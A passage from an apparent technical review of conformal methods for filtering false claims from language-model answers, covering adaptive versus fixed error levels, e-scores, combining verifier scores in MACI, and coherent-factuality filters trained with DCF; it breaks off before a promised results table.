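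Cherian and colleagues also ran the level-adaptive method with an equal-weight mixture of the signals in place of the trained score. Both versions kept about the same share of claims, but the trained score gave higher stated levels. This is expected when the level function aims for 70% retention, since a better score reaches that target with a smaller α. At a fixed level, a better score keeps more claims, but under an adaptive level it mostly strengthens the guarantee. Comparing scores under an adaptive level therefore requires looking at both the share of claims kept and the stated level. For example, the model's internal probability of "true" gave some of the highest stated levels of any single signal but kept markedly fewer claims.

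The stated levels depend on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a level of 63% is the probability that this model would label every retained claim as supported. If its labels are too lenient, the true reliability is lower. Cherian and colleagues avoided this problem in an artificial regression task, where they could calculate true coverage exactly. They chose levels to keep prediction intervals shorter than 500, and the stated levels closely matched the true ones.

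When Cherian and colleagues required that no false claim remain in a biography, their method was unlikely to state a level above 50%. Below that level, an answer may well be more likely than not to contain a falsehood, so the guarantee is of little use. When they allowed three false claims per biography, they could aim to keep 80% of the claims and still state higher levels, though the guarantee was weaker.

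### Choosing the level after seeing the answer

The level function must be fixed before calibration, but a user may prefer to look at the filtered answer first. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who filters a mathematical solution at α = 0.1 and keeps the first two steps. The same two steps would have survived at α = 0.01, so the user is tempted to claim 99% reliability instead of 90%. An ordinary conformal guarantee doesn't cover that claim, because the user chose the level after seeing the scores.

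Cherian and colleagues' level function must be fixed in advance, but its inputs can include summaries of the new response's scores. In the medical experiment, they included the mean and standard deviation of the frequency scores. Dhillon and colleagues' statement that the function must be independent of the scores is therefore stricter than necessary.

Their own method allows any choice of level after the fact. It treats the steps of a solution up to a given point as a partial answer and gives each partial answer a positive value f, which should be high when all the steps are correct. For each calibration response i, f*_i is the highest value given to an incorrect partial answer, or 0 if there is none. The e-score of a new partial answer is

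(f + Σ f*_i) / ((n+1) · f),

where the sum runs over the n calibration responses. A low e-score means the partial answer is probably correct. The user keeps partial answers with e-scores up to α and can choose α after seeing them all. A user who wants to keep a certain fraction of the partial answers can take the highest e-score among them as α, which serves much the same purpose as Cherian and colleagues' retention target.

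The method guarantees that

E[1{an incorrect answer survives} / α] ≤ 1.

The guarantee requires an average to be at most 1, where each answer with an error counts as 1/α and each answer without one counts as 0. An error at α = 0.01 therefore counts as 100, and an error at α = 0.5 counts as 2. If α is fixed, this is the usual guarantee that the error rate is at most α. If α varies, the guarantee is weaker than requiring each stated level to be calibrated. Suppose half of the answers have a stated level of 90% but contain errors 20% of the time, while the other half have a stated level of 60% and never contain errors. The average is 0.5 × 0.2/0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so the guarantee holds even though the actual rates of error-free answers are 80% and 100%, not 90% and 60%.

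E-scores are also more sensitive to extreme mistakes than an ordinary filter is. Dhillon and colleagues' options for f include the estimated odds of being correct, p/(1−p). Suppose 99 calibration responses each have f*_i = 1, and a new partial answer has p = 0.99, so f = 99. Its e-score is 198/9,900 = 0.02. If the verifier had given one incorrect calibration answer a probability of 0.999, that response's f*_i would be 999 and the e-score would rise to 0.12. An ordinary filter at α = 0.1 would use the 90th-smallest of the 99 conformity scores, and this mistake would not change that score.

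Related classification methods also let the size of the output determine the level. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, give a guarantee that holds for all coverage levels at once, so an analyst who gets an uninformative set can switch to a lower one. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) caps the number of labels in a set and then computes the error level. In one example, a cap of five labels gave an error level of 0.07. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, extend this approach by estimating the average error level from the calibration data. Their main guarantee, which is approximate, is that coverage is at least one minus that average. Like the constant function class, it provides little assurance that the level for any particular case is accurate.

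### Should the level be fixed?

Several claim filters from 2026 keep the level fixed. Rubashevskii and colleagues vary the cutoff with the prompt but aim for the same coverage everywhere, and *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests fixed targets between 80% and 95%. Noh and colleagues argue that only a fixed level suits fields such as medicine and law, where users need a high level they have chosen themselves. They consider a filter that raises α to keep more claims hard to deploy there.

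They compared the two approaches on the Wikipedia biographies, this time allowing no false claims. They set the adaptive method's retention target to the average retention of their own method, MACI, which ran at a fixed α of 0.1.

| Page views of the person | Coverage, adaptive level | Retention, adaptive level | Coverage, MACI | Retention, MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 71% | 24% | 91% | 29% |
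| Medium | 73% | 26% | 90% | 27% |
| High | 74% | 28% | 90% | 31% |
| All | 72% | 26% | 90% | 28% |

MACI clearly did better here, with 18 points more coverage and slightly higher retention. The paper's main results put MACI's retention at this target at 25%, however, so the two methods may have kept about the same share. The gap is weak evidence about adaptive levels, because the methods also used different claim scores and different rules for setting the threshold. In Noh and colleagues' tests, Cherian and colleagues' conditional method kept 11% of claims at a fixed target of 90%, less than half of MACI's share, and 19% at 80%. Extending that trend to 72% coverage gives a retention of about 25%, close to the adaptive version's 26%. The adaptive version therefore kept roughly what a uniformly lower level would have kept. A fairer test would use the same score and threshold rule for both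 approaches and vary only the level.

The adaptive method didn't guarantee 90% coverage, so 72% is also not a failure in itself. It would be a failure if it fell short of the method's stated levels. Noh and colleagues plot those levels but don't give their average, so the comparison doesn't show whether 72% matches them.

The best defence of the adaptive method is that it shows users its lower level. When the score is weak, a fixed filter deletes more claims instead, and a user who gets a blank answer at 90% learns nothing about shingles vaccines. With the longer answer and its 63% label, the user can check the claims or ask a doctor. This defence assumes that people read the label and act on it. Someone who takes any filtered text as verified would be worse off with the longer answer, particularly on difficult questions, where the level is lowest.

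Cherian and colleagues point out that α(X) can also depend on the stakes, with a stricter level for high-stakes prompts than for others. A designer could hold answers about drug doses to 95% and let the level vary elsewhere. This addresses much of Noh and colleagues' objection, but the answers about doses would again lose most of their claims unless the score improved.

A fixed level is better when software acts on the answer without a person checking it, or when one false claim does far more harm than several missing true ones, for example when adding a drug dose to a patient's record. An adaptive level is better when someone will check the claims and missing a lead would be a serious loss, for example when listing approved drugs that might treat a new disease.

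Medical uses can suit either a fixed or a varying level. Gauthier and colleagues use diagnosis to argue for a varying level. A doctor with little time needs a short list of possible conditions, and can check whether the estimated coverage is still above, say, 99% before relying on it. The doctor can reject the list, but a patient reading a chatbot's answer at home may not think to do that.

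## How are several signals combined into one score?

A better claim score lets the filter keep more claims or give a stronger guarantee about those it keeps, whether the error level is fixed or adaptive. No single signal is reliable for every claim, so designers usually compute several for each claim and combine them into one score. Combining signals helps most when they are wrong about different claims, so the source of each signal matters.

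### The base signals

Cherian and colleagues used a frequency score to measure how well a claim agrees with five resampled answers. They marked each answer 1 if it supported the claim, −1 if it contradicted it and 0 if it didn't mention it, then averaged the marks. A claim that three answers support and two leave out gets 0.6. This score took the most computation of their four signals because each response needed five extra answers and five checks.

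The frequency score also has only 11 possible values, so many claims tie. Suppose there are 100 calibration responses and α is 0.1, which puts the threshold at the 91st-smallest conformity score. If nine responses contain a false claim that all five new answers support, the threshold is at most 0.8, and the filter can keep every claim with a score of 1. A tenth such response raises the threshold to 1, and a filter that keeps only claims above the threshold then deletes everything. Adding a small amount of a second signal breaks such ties, so combining signals can help even when the second one is weak.

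The model receives the whole list of claims in one call and must state the probability that each is true, to three significant figures. A model that has learned a falsehood will usually give it a high probability, and the numbers tend to depend on the prompt. Noh and colleagues instruct their models to give widely accepted claims 0.8 to 0.9 and uncertain ones 0.4 to 0.6, but they don't describe what 0.7 means. Such scores can rank claims well even if they aren't accurate probabilities.

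To get the token probability, the designer asks the model to label each claim T or F and reads the probability it gave to that label. If the label is F, the designer subtracts that probability from 1. This takes one short call and gives a finely graded score, but only some providers reveal token probabilities. The model also writes all the labels in a single reply, so earlier labels can influence later ones.

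Using a claim's position in the response as a signal requires no extra computation. Position helps if errors are more common towards the end of an answer, but it doesn't reflect the claim's content. A filter that uses only position keeps the same number of opening claims from every long response. If the first claim is false in clearly more than a tenth of responses, that filter has to delete every claim at α = 0.1.

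Apart from position, these signals all come from the model that wrote the answer, so they tend to share its mistakes. If GPT-3.5-Turbo has learned the wrong birthplace for someone, it may repeat the error in new answers, state a high probability for it and mark it T, in which case no weighting of these three signals can reveal the error.

Retrieved text provides evidence from outside the model. An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Chen and colleagues tested three versions:

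- The document score compares the claim with the whole reference text at once.
- The average score compares it with each sentence separately and averages the results that aren't neutral.
- The conservative score marks a claim as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it, and as supported only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it.

The conservative score is unreliable when the reference is long. If the entailment model wrongly flags a contradiction in 1% of sentences, and these errors are independent, a true claim checked against a 200-sentence article has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. Comparing a claim with one sentence at a time can also miss a claim that draws on two of them. Rehman and Yeh's score measures how closely a claim matches the retrieved passages, so a sentence with one wrong date can still score highly. None of these scores can confirm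 a true claim that the retrieved text leaves out.

A separate verifier model can draw on its own knowledge instead. Noh and colleagues gave the prompt and one claim to each of three language models, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, and asked for a probability between 0 and 1. These models didn't write the answers, so they should be less likely to repeat the mistakes in them, although models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

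### Comparing scorers when a reference is available

Chen and colleagues compared entailment models with prompted language models on 1,050 problems from MATH, 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, and FActScore biographies of 601 people, with each person's Wikipedia page as the reference. GPT-5 nano extracted the claims and labelled them true or false.

The experiments with prompted models covered 16 versions of the prompt with four language models at five coverage targets from 75% to 95%. Asking for a number instead of a yes or no helped consistently, and so did averaging several replies. Asking the model to reason step by step or to highlight supporting evidence didn't help reliably.

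Ties may explain much of this. A yes-or-no score has two values, so every false claim that gets a yes ties with the most reliable true claims. If more than a fraction α of responses contain such a claim, the filter has to delete everything. Averaging five yes-or-no replies gives six possible values, and averaging five numbers gives many more. Averaging also reduces the effect of random variation between replies, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes in all five.

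Giving the prompted model the reference text raised the share of true claims kept, but using a larger model didn't reliably help. Larger Llama models produced better scores, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, sometimes did better than larger ones. At a 95% target, answers filtered with its scores were as likely to contain enough correct information to answer the question as those filtered with the 32-billion-parameter version. But filtering with any of these scores keeps few true claims at strict targets, so a comparison there may show little difference even if one model is better.

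On biographies, the document score from DeBERTa, a small entailment model with 184 million parameters, matched or beat the prompted models. On MATH, the prompted models kept more true claims and left fewer blank answers. This difference makes sense because a biography's claims mostly restate its source, while a step in a solution may follow from the reference without appearing in it.

Chen and colleagues put the saving in computation at over 100 times, but their own estimates give a smaller, though still large, ratio for the main comparison. For 2,000 tokens, they estimate 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations for DeBERTa and 1.44 × 10¹³ for gpt-oss-20b, which is 29 times as many. The ratio is 67 for Qwen3-8B and about 300 for DeepSeek-R1. Averaging five replies from gpt-oss-20b would raise its ratio to between 90 and 150, depending on whether the system must reprocess the prompt for each reply.

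Two features of the experiment limit how far the rankings generalize. Chen and colleagues assumed perfect retrieval, so the reference always contained the information needed to answer the question. In practice, a search can return the wrong page, which would hurt the entailment scores most. The labels are also noisy. On 200 biography claims, GPT-5 nano agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. GPT-5 nano is therefore about as consistent as a human labeller, but a true claim mislabelled as false can raise the threshold just as a false claim would. Small differences between scorers may come from labelling errors.

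### Two verifiers with different blind spots

Suppose nine calibration responses each contain one false claim, which two verifiers score. At α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth-smallest of the nine conformity scores in each column, which is the second-highest.

| False claim in response | Verifier A | Verifier B | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
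| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| **Threshold** | **0.90** | **0.90** | **0.55** | **0.30** |

A new response has five true claims. Verifier A scores them 0.92, 0.85, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.50, and verifier B scores them 0.80, 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.40. Their averages are 0.86, 0.90, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45. Filtering by either verifier's score alone keeps one claim, while filtering by the average keeps four, because each verifier's worst mistakes fall on claims that the other scores correctly.

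If verifier B had also given the first two false claims 0.95 and 0.90, their averages would be 0.95 and 0.90, and the threshold would rise back to 0.90. If the verifiers shared only the first mistake, both giving that claim 0.95, the threshold would be 0.60 and the filter would still keep four claims.

The same dependence appears in the variance of an average. If M verifiers have errors with variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average has error variance

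σ² · (r + (1 − r)/M).

Averaging three verifiers cuts the variance to 47% of its original value if their correlation is 0.2, but only to 87% if it is 0.8. Adding more samples from one model soon stops reducing the variance much, because the samples share the model's systematic errors.

Noh and colleagues checked how much their verifiers' errors overlap. They took only the false claims from the medical questions and recorded which ones each model recognised as false. They then measured the Jaccard distance between pairs of models. This is the number of claims that exactly one of the two models recognised, divided by the number that at least one recognised. The distances were high, so averaging should help.

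### From equal weights to trees

Equal weights need no labelled data and can't overfit. They work well when the signals have the same scale and similar quality, as with verifiers that all return probabilities. In the example, moving the weights away from one half in either direction raises the threshold, so training wouldn't improve on equal weights. Equal weights are a worse choice for Cherian and colleagues' four signals, because these have different ranges and measure different things, such as a claim's position and its token probability.

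Learned linear weights correct for differences in scale and quality between signals. With one weight per signal, a modest number of labelled responses is enough to learn them, but each signal can only raise or lower the score at a constant rate.

Logistic regression also starts from a weighted sum and then converts it to a probability:

P(claim is true) = σ(b + w₁s₁ + … + w_k s_k),

where s₁ to s_k are the signals and σ is the sigmoid function. A filter with a single cutoff would keep exactly the same claims if it used the weighted sum directly, because σ doesn't change their order. The conversion matters for a product rule, which also depends on the scores' values. If 98% of the claims that verifiers rate at 0.85 are true, multiplying ten such ratings gives 0.20, while multiplying the corrected values gives 0.82.

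Tree ensembles can learn rules that no weighted sum can express. A decision tree sorts claims into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions about their signals and assigns each group a score. An ensemble adds up or averages the scores from many trees. In the example, the best rule is to give a claim a high score only if both verifiers do. Using the lower of the two verifier scores does this and keeps all five true claims, one more than using their average. Trees can approximate the lower score, but a weighted sum can't. They could also learn to give agreement across samples less weight when the retrieved text contradicts the claim.

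This flexibility has drawbacks. Taking the lower of the two scores works here only because both verifiers gave the true claims fairly high scores. A verifier with gaps in its knowledge would lower the scores of many true claims. Trees can also fit chance patterns in a small training set, and they bring back ties, since a single tree with 16 final groups gives at most 16 different scores. Conditional boosting cannot adjust a tree's yes-or-no questions by following a gradient, but a designer could train the trees separately and use their output as one more signal in a linear score.

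Neither Cherian and colleagues nor Noh and colleagues report comparing their learned weights with logistic regression or trees, so these arguments about what each method can represent don't show which would keep the most claims.

### What training rewards

The training objective is a separate choice from the formula. A designer can fit the weights of the same linear formula to make the probabilities accurate, to let fewer false claims through, or to keep more claims after calibration.

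Logistic regression normally minimises log loss, which is −log p for a true claim with score p and −log(1−p) for a false one. Log loss and squared error, the other common measure of accuracy, are both lowest on average when p equals the true probability, but they penalise confident mistakes very differently.

| Score of a false claim | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
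| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

Log loss suits a conformal filter better because it heavily penalises high-scoring false claims, which set the threshold. But it still adds up losses over all claims. Lowering the scores of five false claims from 0.60 to 0.20 reduces the total by 3.5, while lowering the score of one false claim from 0.99 to 0.85 reduces it by 2.7. Training would favour the first change, even if the threshold depended entirely on the claim at 0.99.

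Noh and colleagues aim at false claims more directly. Their weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the combined score is

p(P, c; w) = w₁p₁(P, c) + w₂p₂(P, c) + w₃p₃(P, c).

For each candidate set of weights, the method finds the cutoff that a share 1−δ of the true claims in a labelled set would pass. It then calculates the share of false claims that also pass, averaged over responses. The method chooses the weights that make this false-positive rate smallest. Without the recall floor of 1−δ, a score could reach a false-positive rate of zero by rejecting everything. With three verifiers, a designer could find good weights by trying all 231 combinations in steps of 0.05.

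Their argument for this objective needs a small correction. If ρ is the share of claims that are true, total retention at a fixed cutoff is

R = ρ · TPR + (1−ρ) · FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the shares of true and false claims that pass. Noh and colleagues say that maximising R means raising TPR and lowering FPR, but R goes up with both. With ρ = 0.9 and a TPR of 0.9, cutting the FPR from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers R from 0.85 to 0.82. The benefit comes later, when calibration finds fewer high-scoring falsehoods and sets a lower threshold.

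The objective also differs from the filter's criterion in two ways. First, it sums the false-positive rates of individual responses, so a response with ten false claims, one of which passes, adds 0.1, while a response whose only false claim passes adds 1. The filter's criterion counts both as failures because it allows no false claim to survive. Second, training chooses the weights that work best at the cutoff set by the recall floor, which may be far from the calibrated cutoff. If the floor requires keeping 90% of true claims but the final filter keeps about half of all claims, training has concentrated on false claims near a much more lenient cutoff than the one the filter uses.

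Conditional boosting avoids that mismatch by optimizing retention after a simulated calibration. But its gradient depends on only a few false claims at each step, while log loss uses every label. When labels are scarce, it is therefore sensible to train for accuracy first and then use boosting to adjust the weights for the filter.

### How MACI fits together

MACI combines the three weighted verifiers with the product rule. The group a new response belongs to determines both the verifiers' weights and the threshold for the product.

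The groups come from simple features. One grouping is based on the estimated risk of false claims, judged from the text alone. Longer responses, lists, numbers and words such as "always" or "cure" raise the estimate, and phrases such as "according to" lower it. Another grouping, for medical questions, uses keywords to identify whether the user wants information, interpretation of symptoms or advice on what to do. With 24 groups, coverage was close to the target on average but varied widely between runs. Merging similar groups into eight clusters made coverage steadier but gave up the exact guarantee for each original group.

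Noh and colleagues tested MACI on 2,000 responses from each of three data sets. They used 1,500 of each set's responses to fit and calibrate the filter and 500 to test it, and averaged the results over 30 runs. MedLFQA and WikiBio are the medical questions and biographies from Cherian and colleagues' experiments. ExpertQA contains questions from specialists in 32 fields, who also judged the claims in the answers. Both baselines used the frequency score. One was Mohri and Hashimoto's filter with a single threshold, and the other was Cherian and colleagues' filter with a prompt-dependent threshold and a fixed level.

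| Data set, 90% target | Single threshold: coverage / retention | Prompt-dependent threshold: coverage / retention | MACI: coverage / retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | 90% / 2% | 90% / 31% | 90% / 50% |
| WikiBio | 90% / 1% | 89% / 11% | 90% / 25% |
| ExpertQA | 91% / 13% | 85% / 17% | 90% / 15% |

On the medical questions and biographies, MACI kept far more claims at essentially the same coverage. But most of these responses came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the verifiers are newer, stronger models. The verifiers may be less useful for checking a model as capable as they are.

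The ExpertQA result is much weaker. MACI kept two percentage points more than the single threshold and two fewer than the prompt-dependent threshold, which missed the coverage target. MACI's retention figures are also inconsistent. It kept 21% or 22% in each of the three subject areas that make up the data set, but only 15% overall. An overall figure from the same run would have to be close to the figures for the subject areas, so they probably come from separate calibrations or one of them is wrong. Even 22% is less than half of what MACI kept on the medical questions.

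### Where MACI's gain comes from

Noh and colleagues also ran MACI with the frequency score in place of the verifiers, to isolate the verifiers' effect. The table shows retention on the medical questions at a 90% target.

| Risk group | Prompt-dependent threshold, frequency score | MACI's filter, frequency score | MACI's filter, three verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 49% | 52% |
| Medium | 39% | 46% | 46% |
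| High | 22% | 36% | 41% |

Averaged over the three groups, MACI kept 12 percentage points more than the prompt-dependent threshold. About ten of those points came from changing the filter, and fewer than three came from replacing the frequency score with the verifiers. Coverage in the low-risk group was 89% with the verifiers and 91% with the frequency score, so part of the gain from the verifiers may reflect a more lenient threshold. On this evidence, five resampled answers were nearly as informative as three large verifiers.

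The product rule doesn't explain most of the ten points either. The product and an average of the claim scores gave identical retention at the 90% target in the low- and medium-risk groups. In the high-risk group, the product kept 41% and the average 36%, but coverage was 89% for the product and 91% for the average. Some form of aggregation may still be important, since both versions combine several claims, unlike a cutoff that depends only on the highest-scoring false claim.

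MACI's gain may also come from setting a separate threshold for each group. The prompt-dependent method can do the same if its features include an indicator for each group, but its coverage ranged from 86% to 93% across the three kinds of medical question, which suggests that this test left those indicators out. Adding them would make the comparison fairer and show how much of the gain comes from the groups and how much from combining claims.

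There is less evidence for learned weights. Noh and colleagues' charts show that an equal-weight average has a lower false-positive rate, lower squared error and higher retention than a single verifier, and that learned weights improve on the average in all three measures. Retention also rose when they used the best pair of verifiers instead of one, and rose again with all three. They don't report the size of these gains as numbers, so the charts support the order of the methods but not a precise estimate of how much training the weights adds.

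### Why 2% and 24% can both be right

On the medical questions at α = 0.1, the frequency score kept 24% of claims in Cherian and colleagues' experiment, which used a prompt-dependent threshold, but only 2% in Noh and colleagues' baseline, which used one threshold for every response. Noh and colleagues' comparable figure is the 31% they got with a prompt-dependent threshold, which is reasonably close to 24% given their smaller sample of responses.

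That explains the direction of the difference, but 2% is still surprisingly low. SelfCheck also scores claims by their consistency with resampled answers. Without conformal calibration, it kept 97% of claims on the medical questions, and 56% of its filtered responses contained no false claims. A filter that returned SelfCheck's output for a random 22.7% of questions and a blank answer for the rest would have coverage of 1 − 0.227 × 0.44 = 0.90 and retention of 0.227 × 0.97 = 22%.

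Random blanking keeps 11 times as many claims as the single-threshold baseline, so beating that baseline proves little. On the biographies, where SelfCheck kept 97% of claims with 12% coverage, the same calculation shows that random blanking would keep 11%. The prompt-dependent threshold clearly beat random blanking on the medical questions but only equalled it on the biographies. MACI kept 50% of claims on the medical questions and 25% on the biographies, more than twice as many as random blanking in both cases.

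Ties may partly explain the baseline's low retention. On ExpertQA, the single-threshold filter had 91% coverage and 13% retention whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%. This would happen if the threshold had reached the highest possible score and the filter kept every claim tied with it. A valid filter would have deleted those claims at the 95% target. On the medical questions, coverage followed the target, so those results show no such direct sign of ties, and neither paper explains why retention was so low.

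### Running time

Noh and colleagues timed the methods on 500 biographies, using Llama-3.3-70B to generate the scores.

| Method | Scoring time per response | Calibration time | Total for 500 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACI | 1.20 s | 3.24 s | 599 s |
| Prompt-dependent threshold with frequency score | 3.25 s | 10.33 s | 1,644 s |

MACI took a little over a third of the time, and almost all of the saving came from scoring. A verifier reads the prompt and claims once, while the frequency score requires generating several new answers. A more elaborate consistency check, which builds a graph of facts from the resampled answers, took 19.30 seconds per response.

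Only one scoring model appears in the timing experiment, but the full version of MACI uses three. If all three run at the same time, scoring takes as long as the slowest one. If they run one after another at similar speeds, it takes about 3.6 seconds per response, slightly longer than the frequency score. Either way, MACI needs roughly three times the computation of a single verifier, and it improves retention over the frequency score by zero to five percentage points at the 90% target.

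## How is a score trained when each claim depends on earlier steps?

A reader can check a person's birthplace without knowing where that person worked, so a filter can judge the claims in a biography one at a time. In a proof or a calculation, most steps follow from earlier ones, so deleting a doubtful step can leave a later one unsupported, even if both are true. A filter for reasoning therefore has to delete some claims together, and training has to account for these dependencies.

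### Steps that rest on other steps

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, by Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues, sets a stricter standard for answers whose claims depend on earlier steps. A sequence of claims is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. What counts as accepted depends on the question. For example, most solutions can assume that √2 is irrational, unless the question asks for a proof of that fact.

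Suppose the steps of that proof have the scores below, and the threshold is 0.70. A step's ancestors are all the earlier steps it relies on, directly or through other steps.

| Step | Own score | Lowest score among the step and its ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q share no factor | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2. Then p² = 2q² | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3. So p² is even | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 4. So p is even, and p = 2k | 0.85 | 0.60 |
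| 5. Then q² = 2k², so q is even | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6. So p and q share a factor of 2, contradicting step 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

An ordinary filter deletes only step 2, so the reader no longer learns why p² should be even. The coherent filter also deletes every step that depends on step 2, directly or indirectly, which leaves only step 1.

A claim v passes the coherent filter only if it and all its ancestors clear the threshold. That is the same as running an ordinary filter with the score

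s̃(v) = min s(u), taken over v and its ancestors u.

The usual guarantee therefore still holds, and an answer's conformity score is the highest s̃ among its false claims. Taking the minimum makes early steps unusually important. Raising step 2 from 0.60 to 0.80 would restore all five deleted steps. The minimum can also lower the threshold, because a false step scored at 0.95 counts as only 0.40 if it relies on a step scored at 0.40.

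Rubin-Toles and colleagues had annotators judge whether each step would be true if the steps it relies on were true. If a solution makes an arithmetic slip and then reasons correctly from it, only the slip counts as false, since the method can't keep the later steps without it. GPT-4o drew the graphs showing which steps rely on which. Its first ten graphs all met the method's requirements, compared with four of the first ten from Llama-3.1-70B. The coverage guarantee doesn't require a good graph if people judge the retained steps directly, but step-by-step labels do rely on the graph, because a missing link can hide that a step has lost its support.

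On MATH problems from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, the coherent filter kept close to 80% of claims at 90% coverage. GPT's first solutions contained errors 28% of the time. When GPT had to complete its own solutions after they were filtered at α = 0.05, the error rate fell to 10% with the coherent filter and only to 26% with the ordinary one.

The claim score in these experiments was a hand-made rule. It gave half the weight to the claim's own risk, based on the frequency score, and half to the median risk of the claims that depend on it.

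### Smoothing the coherent filter

Hittesdorf and colleagues replaced that rule with a trained score. Their method, differentiable coherent factuality (DCF), is a form of conformal training that includes the graph. Each round computes a smoothed threshold from one part of the training responses and uses it to filter another part.

DCF works with risks, r_v = C − score, where C is a constant. The filter keeps claims whose risk is at or below a threshold τ. The candidates for τ are the risks of the response's own claims, plus one value below them all and one above. For each claim and each candidate, a sigmoid replaces the decision to keep the claim:

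p(v, τ) = σ((τ − r_v)/T).

As before, T is the sigmoid's temperature. A claim should stay only if its ancestors do, so DCF combines their values in a weighted geometric mean:

log q(v, τ) = [log p(v, τ) + γ Σ log p(u, τ)] / (1 + γa).

The sum runs over the claim's ancestors, which number *a*, and γ sets their weight. A plain product would penalise long chains, since ten values of 0.9 have a product of 0.35 but a geometric mean of 0.9.

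The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because many passing steps can outweigh one that fails. Suppose a claim's five ancestors all pass, but its own p is 0.01. The discrete filter would almost certainly delete this claim. With γ = 1, its q is 0.46. With γ = 6, which Hittesdorf and colleagues' search selected at three of eight error levels on MATH, its q is 0.86, so the simulated filter mostly keeps it.

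The next quantity measures whether a candidate threshold lets in false claims. Let Q(τ) be the geometric mean of 1 − q(v, τ) over the response's false claims. The violation score is

V(τ) = 1 − Q(τ)^(1/κ),

where a smaller κ makes the measure stricter. V is near 0 when the filter removes every false claim and near 1 when one clearly gets through.

The exact conformity score is a supremum, the highest risk threshold that keeps all false claims out. DCF approximates it with a weighted average of the candidates. After rescaling τ and V to run from 0 to 1, it gives each candidate a weight proportional to

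exp(β(τ − λV(τ))),

which favours high thresholds but penalises violations. Suppose the candidates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the top two let in a false claim, and λ = 1.5. The exact answer is 0.5. With β = 20, the weighted average is 0.498, but with β = 1, the value Hittesdorf and colleagues used on FELM, it is 0.42.

A smoothed sort then turns the conformity scores from the first part into one threshold, τ̂. Because τ̂ is a ceiling on risk, about 1−α of the scores should lie at or above it, so it should be a low quantile. The paper's formula gives the high quantile instead. This is probably a mistake, because the paper also observes that thresholds reach their maximum once α exceeds the share of problems with errors, which is what would happen with the low quantile.

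For each response in the second part, DCF averages q(v, τ) over the candidate thresholds to get a single retention value, q(v). The weights are proportional to exp(βτ) · σ((τ̂ − τ)/T′), so high candidates count most, while the sigmoid acts as a gate that shuts out those above τ̂. The temperature T′ controls how sharply the gate closes. Finally, the retention loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_v y_iv q_iv,

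where N is the number of responses and y is the claim's label, 1 if true and 0 if false, so training earns nothing directly by keeping false claims.

### What the convergence theorems establish

Both of DCF's theorems hold the score and the graph fixed as the smoothing vanishes. Theorem 3.1 shows that the soft conformity score of a response approaches the exact one as T and κ go to zero and β goes to infinity. The order of these limits matters because the filter must determine which claims to keep before it can find the highest safe threshold, so the proof ties κ and β to T at suitable rates. Theorem 3.2 shows that the claims whose q(v) is at least 0.5 in the limit are exactly those the discrete filter keeps.

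The theorems confirm that DCF smooths the right algorithm, but they don't show that training with ordinary settings finds a good score. They concern the values of the smooth functions, not their gradients. Very close to the limit, the gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere, so training has to stay some distance from the limit.

Hittesdorf and colleagues checked the approximation on MATH problems that contained errors. Soft and exact conformity scores had a correlation of 0.92, and the soft and discrete filters agreed on 90% to 100% of claims, depending on α. In nearly all disagreements, only the discrete filter kept the claim. But the approximation they checked was much sharper than the one used to train the scores. The checks used T = 0.01 and κ = 0.001, while training on MATH used T of 0.1 or 1 and κ between 0.4 and 2.

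After training, DCF uses the score in the original discrete filter. The answer shown to a user must either include or omit each claim, so a retention value of 0.7 can't be used. The coverage proof also depends on the exact rank of a conformity score among the calibration scores, which a smoothed quantile doesn't preserve. As in other conformal training, errors in the approximation can make the discrete filter keep fewer claims, but they don't affect its coverage guarantee.

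### How much more did DCF keep?

For the MATH experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote solutions to 202 competition problems, and two annotators with a strong background in mathematics checked the claims and the links between them. Solutions averaged 7.3 claims, and 81.2% were fully correct, so about 38 had an error. The second data set, FELM, had 710 problems in mathematics, reasoning, science and world knowledge. Those answers averaged 4.0 claims, and 62.4% were fully correct.

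The trained score was a logistic regression on 30 features for MATH and on 7 or 20 for FELM. The features included the frequency score, GPT-5-mini's judgements of whether a step was relevant and consistent with its ancestors, the topic of the problem, and the claim's position in the solution and in the graph. Hittesdorf and colleagues averaged results over 20 splits, each using 70% of the problems for training, 15% for deciding when to stop and 15% for testing.

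The table shows the MATH results. The last column gives the calculated amount that blanking whole solutions at random would keep at DCF's coverage, assuming solutions with and without errors are equally long.

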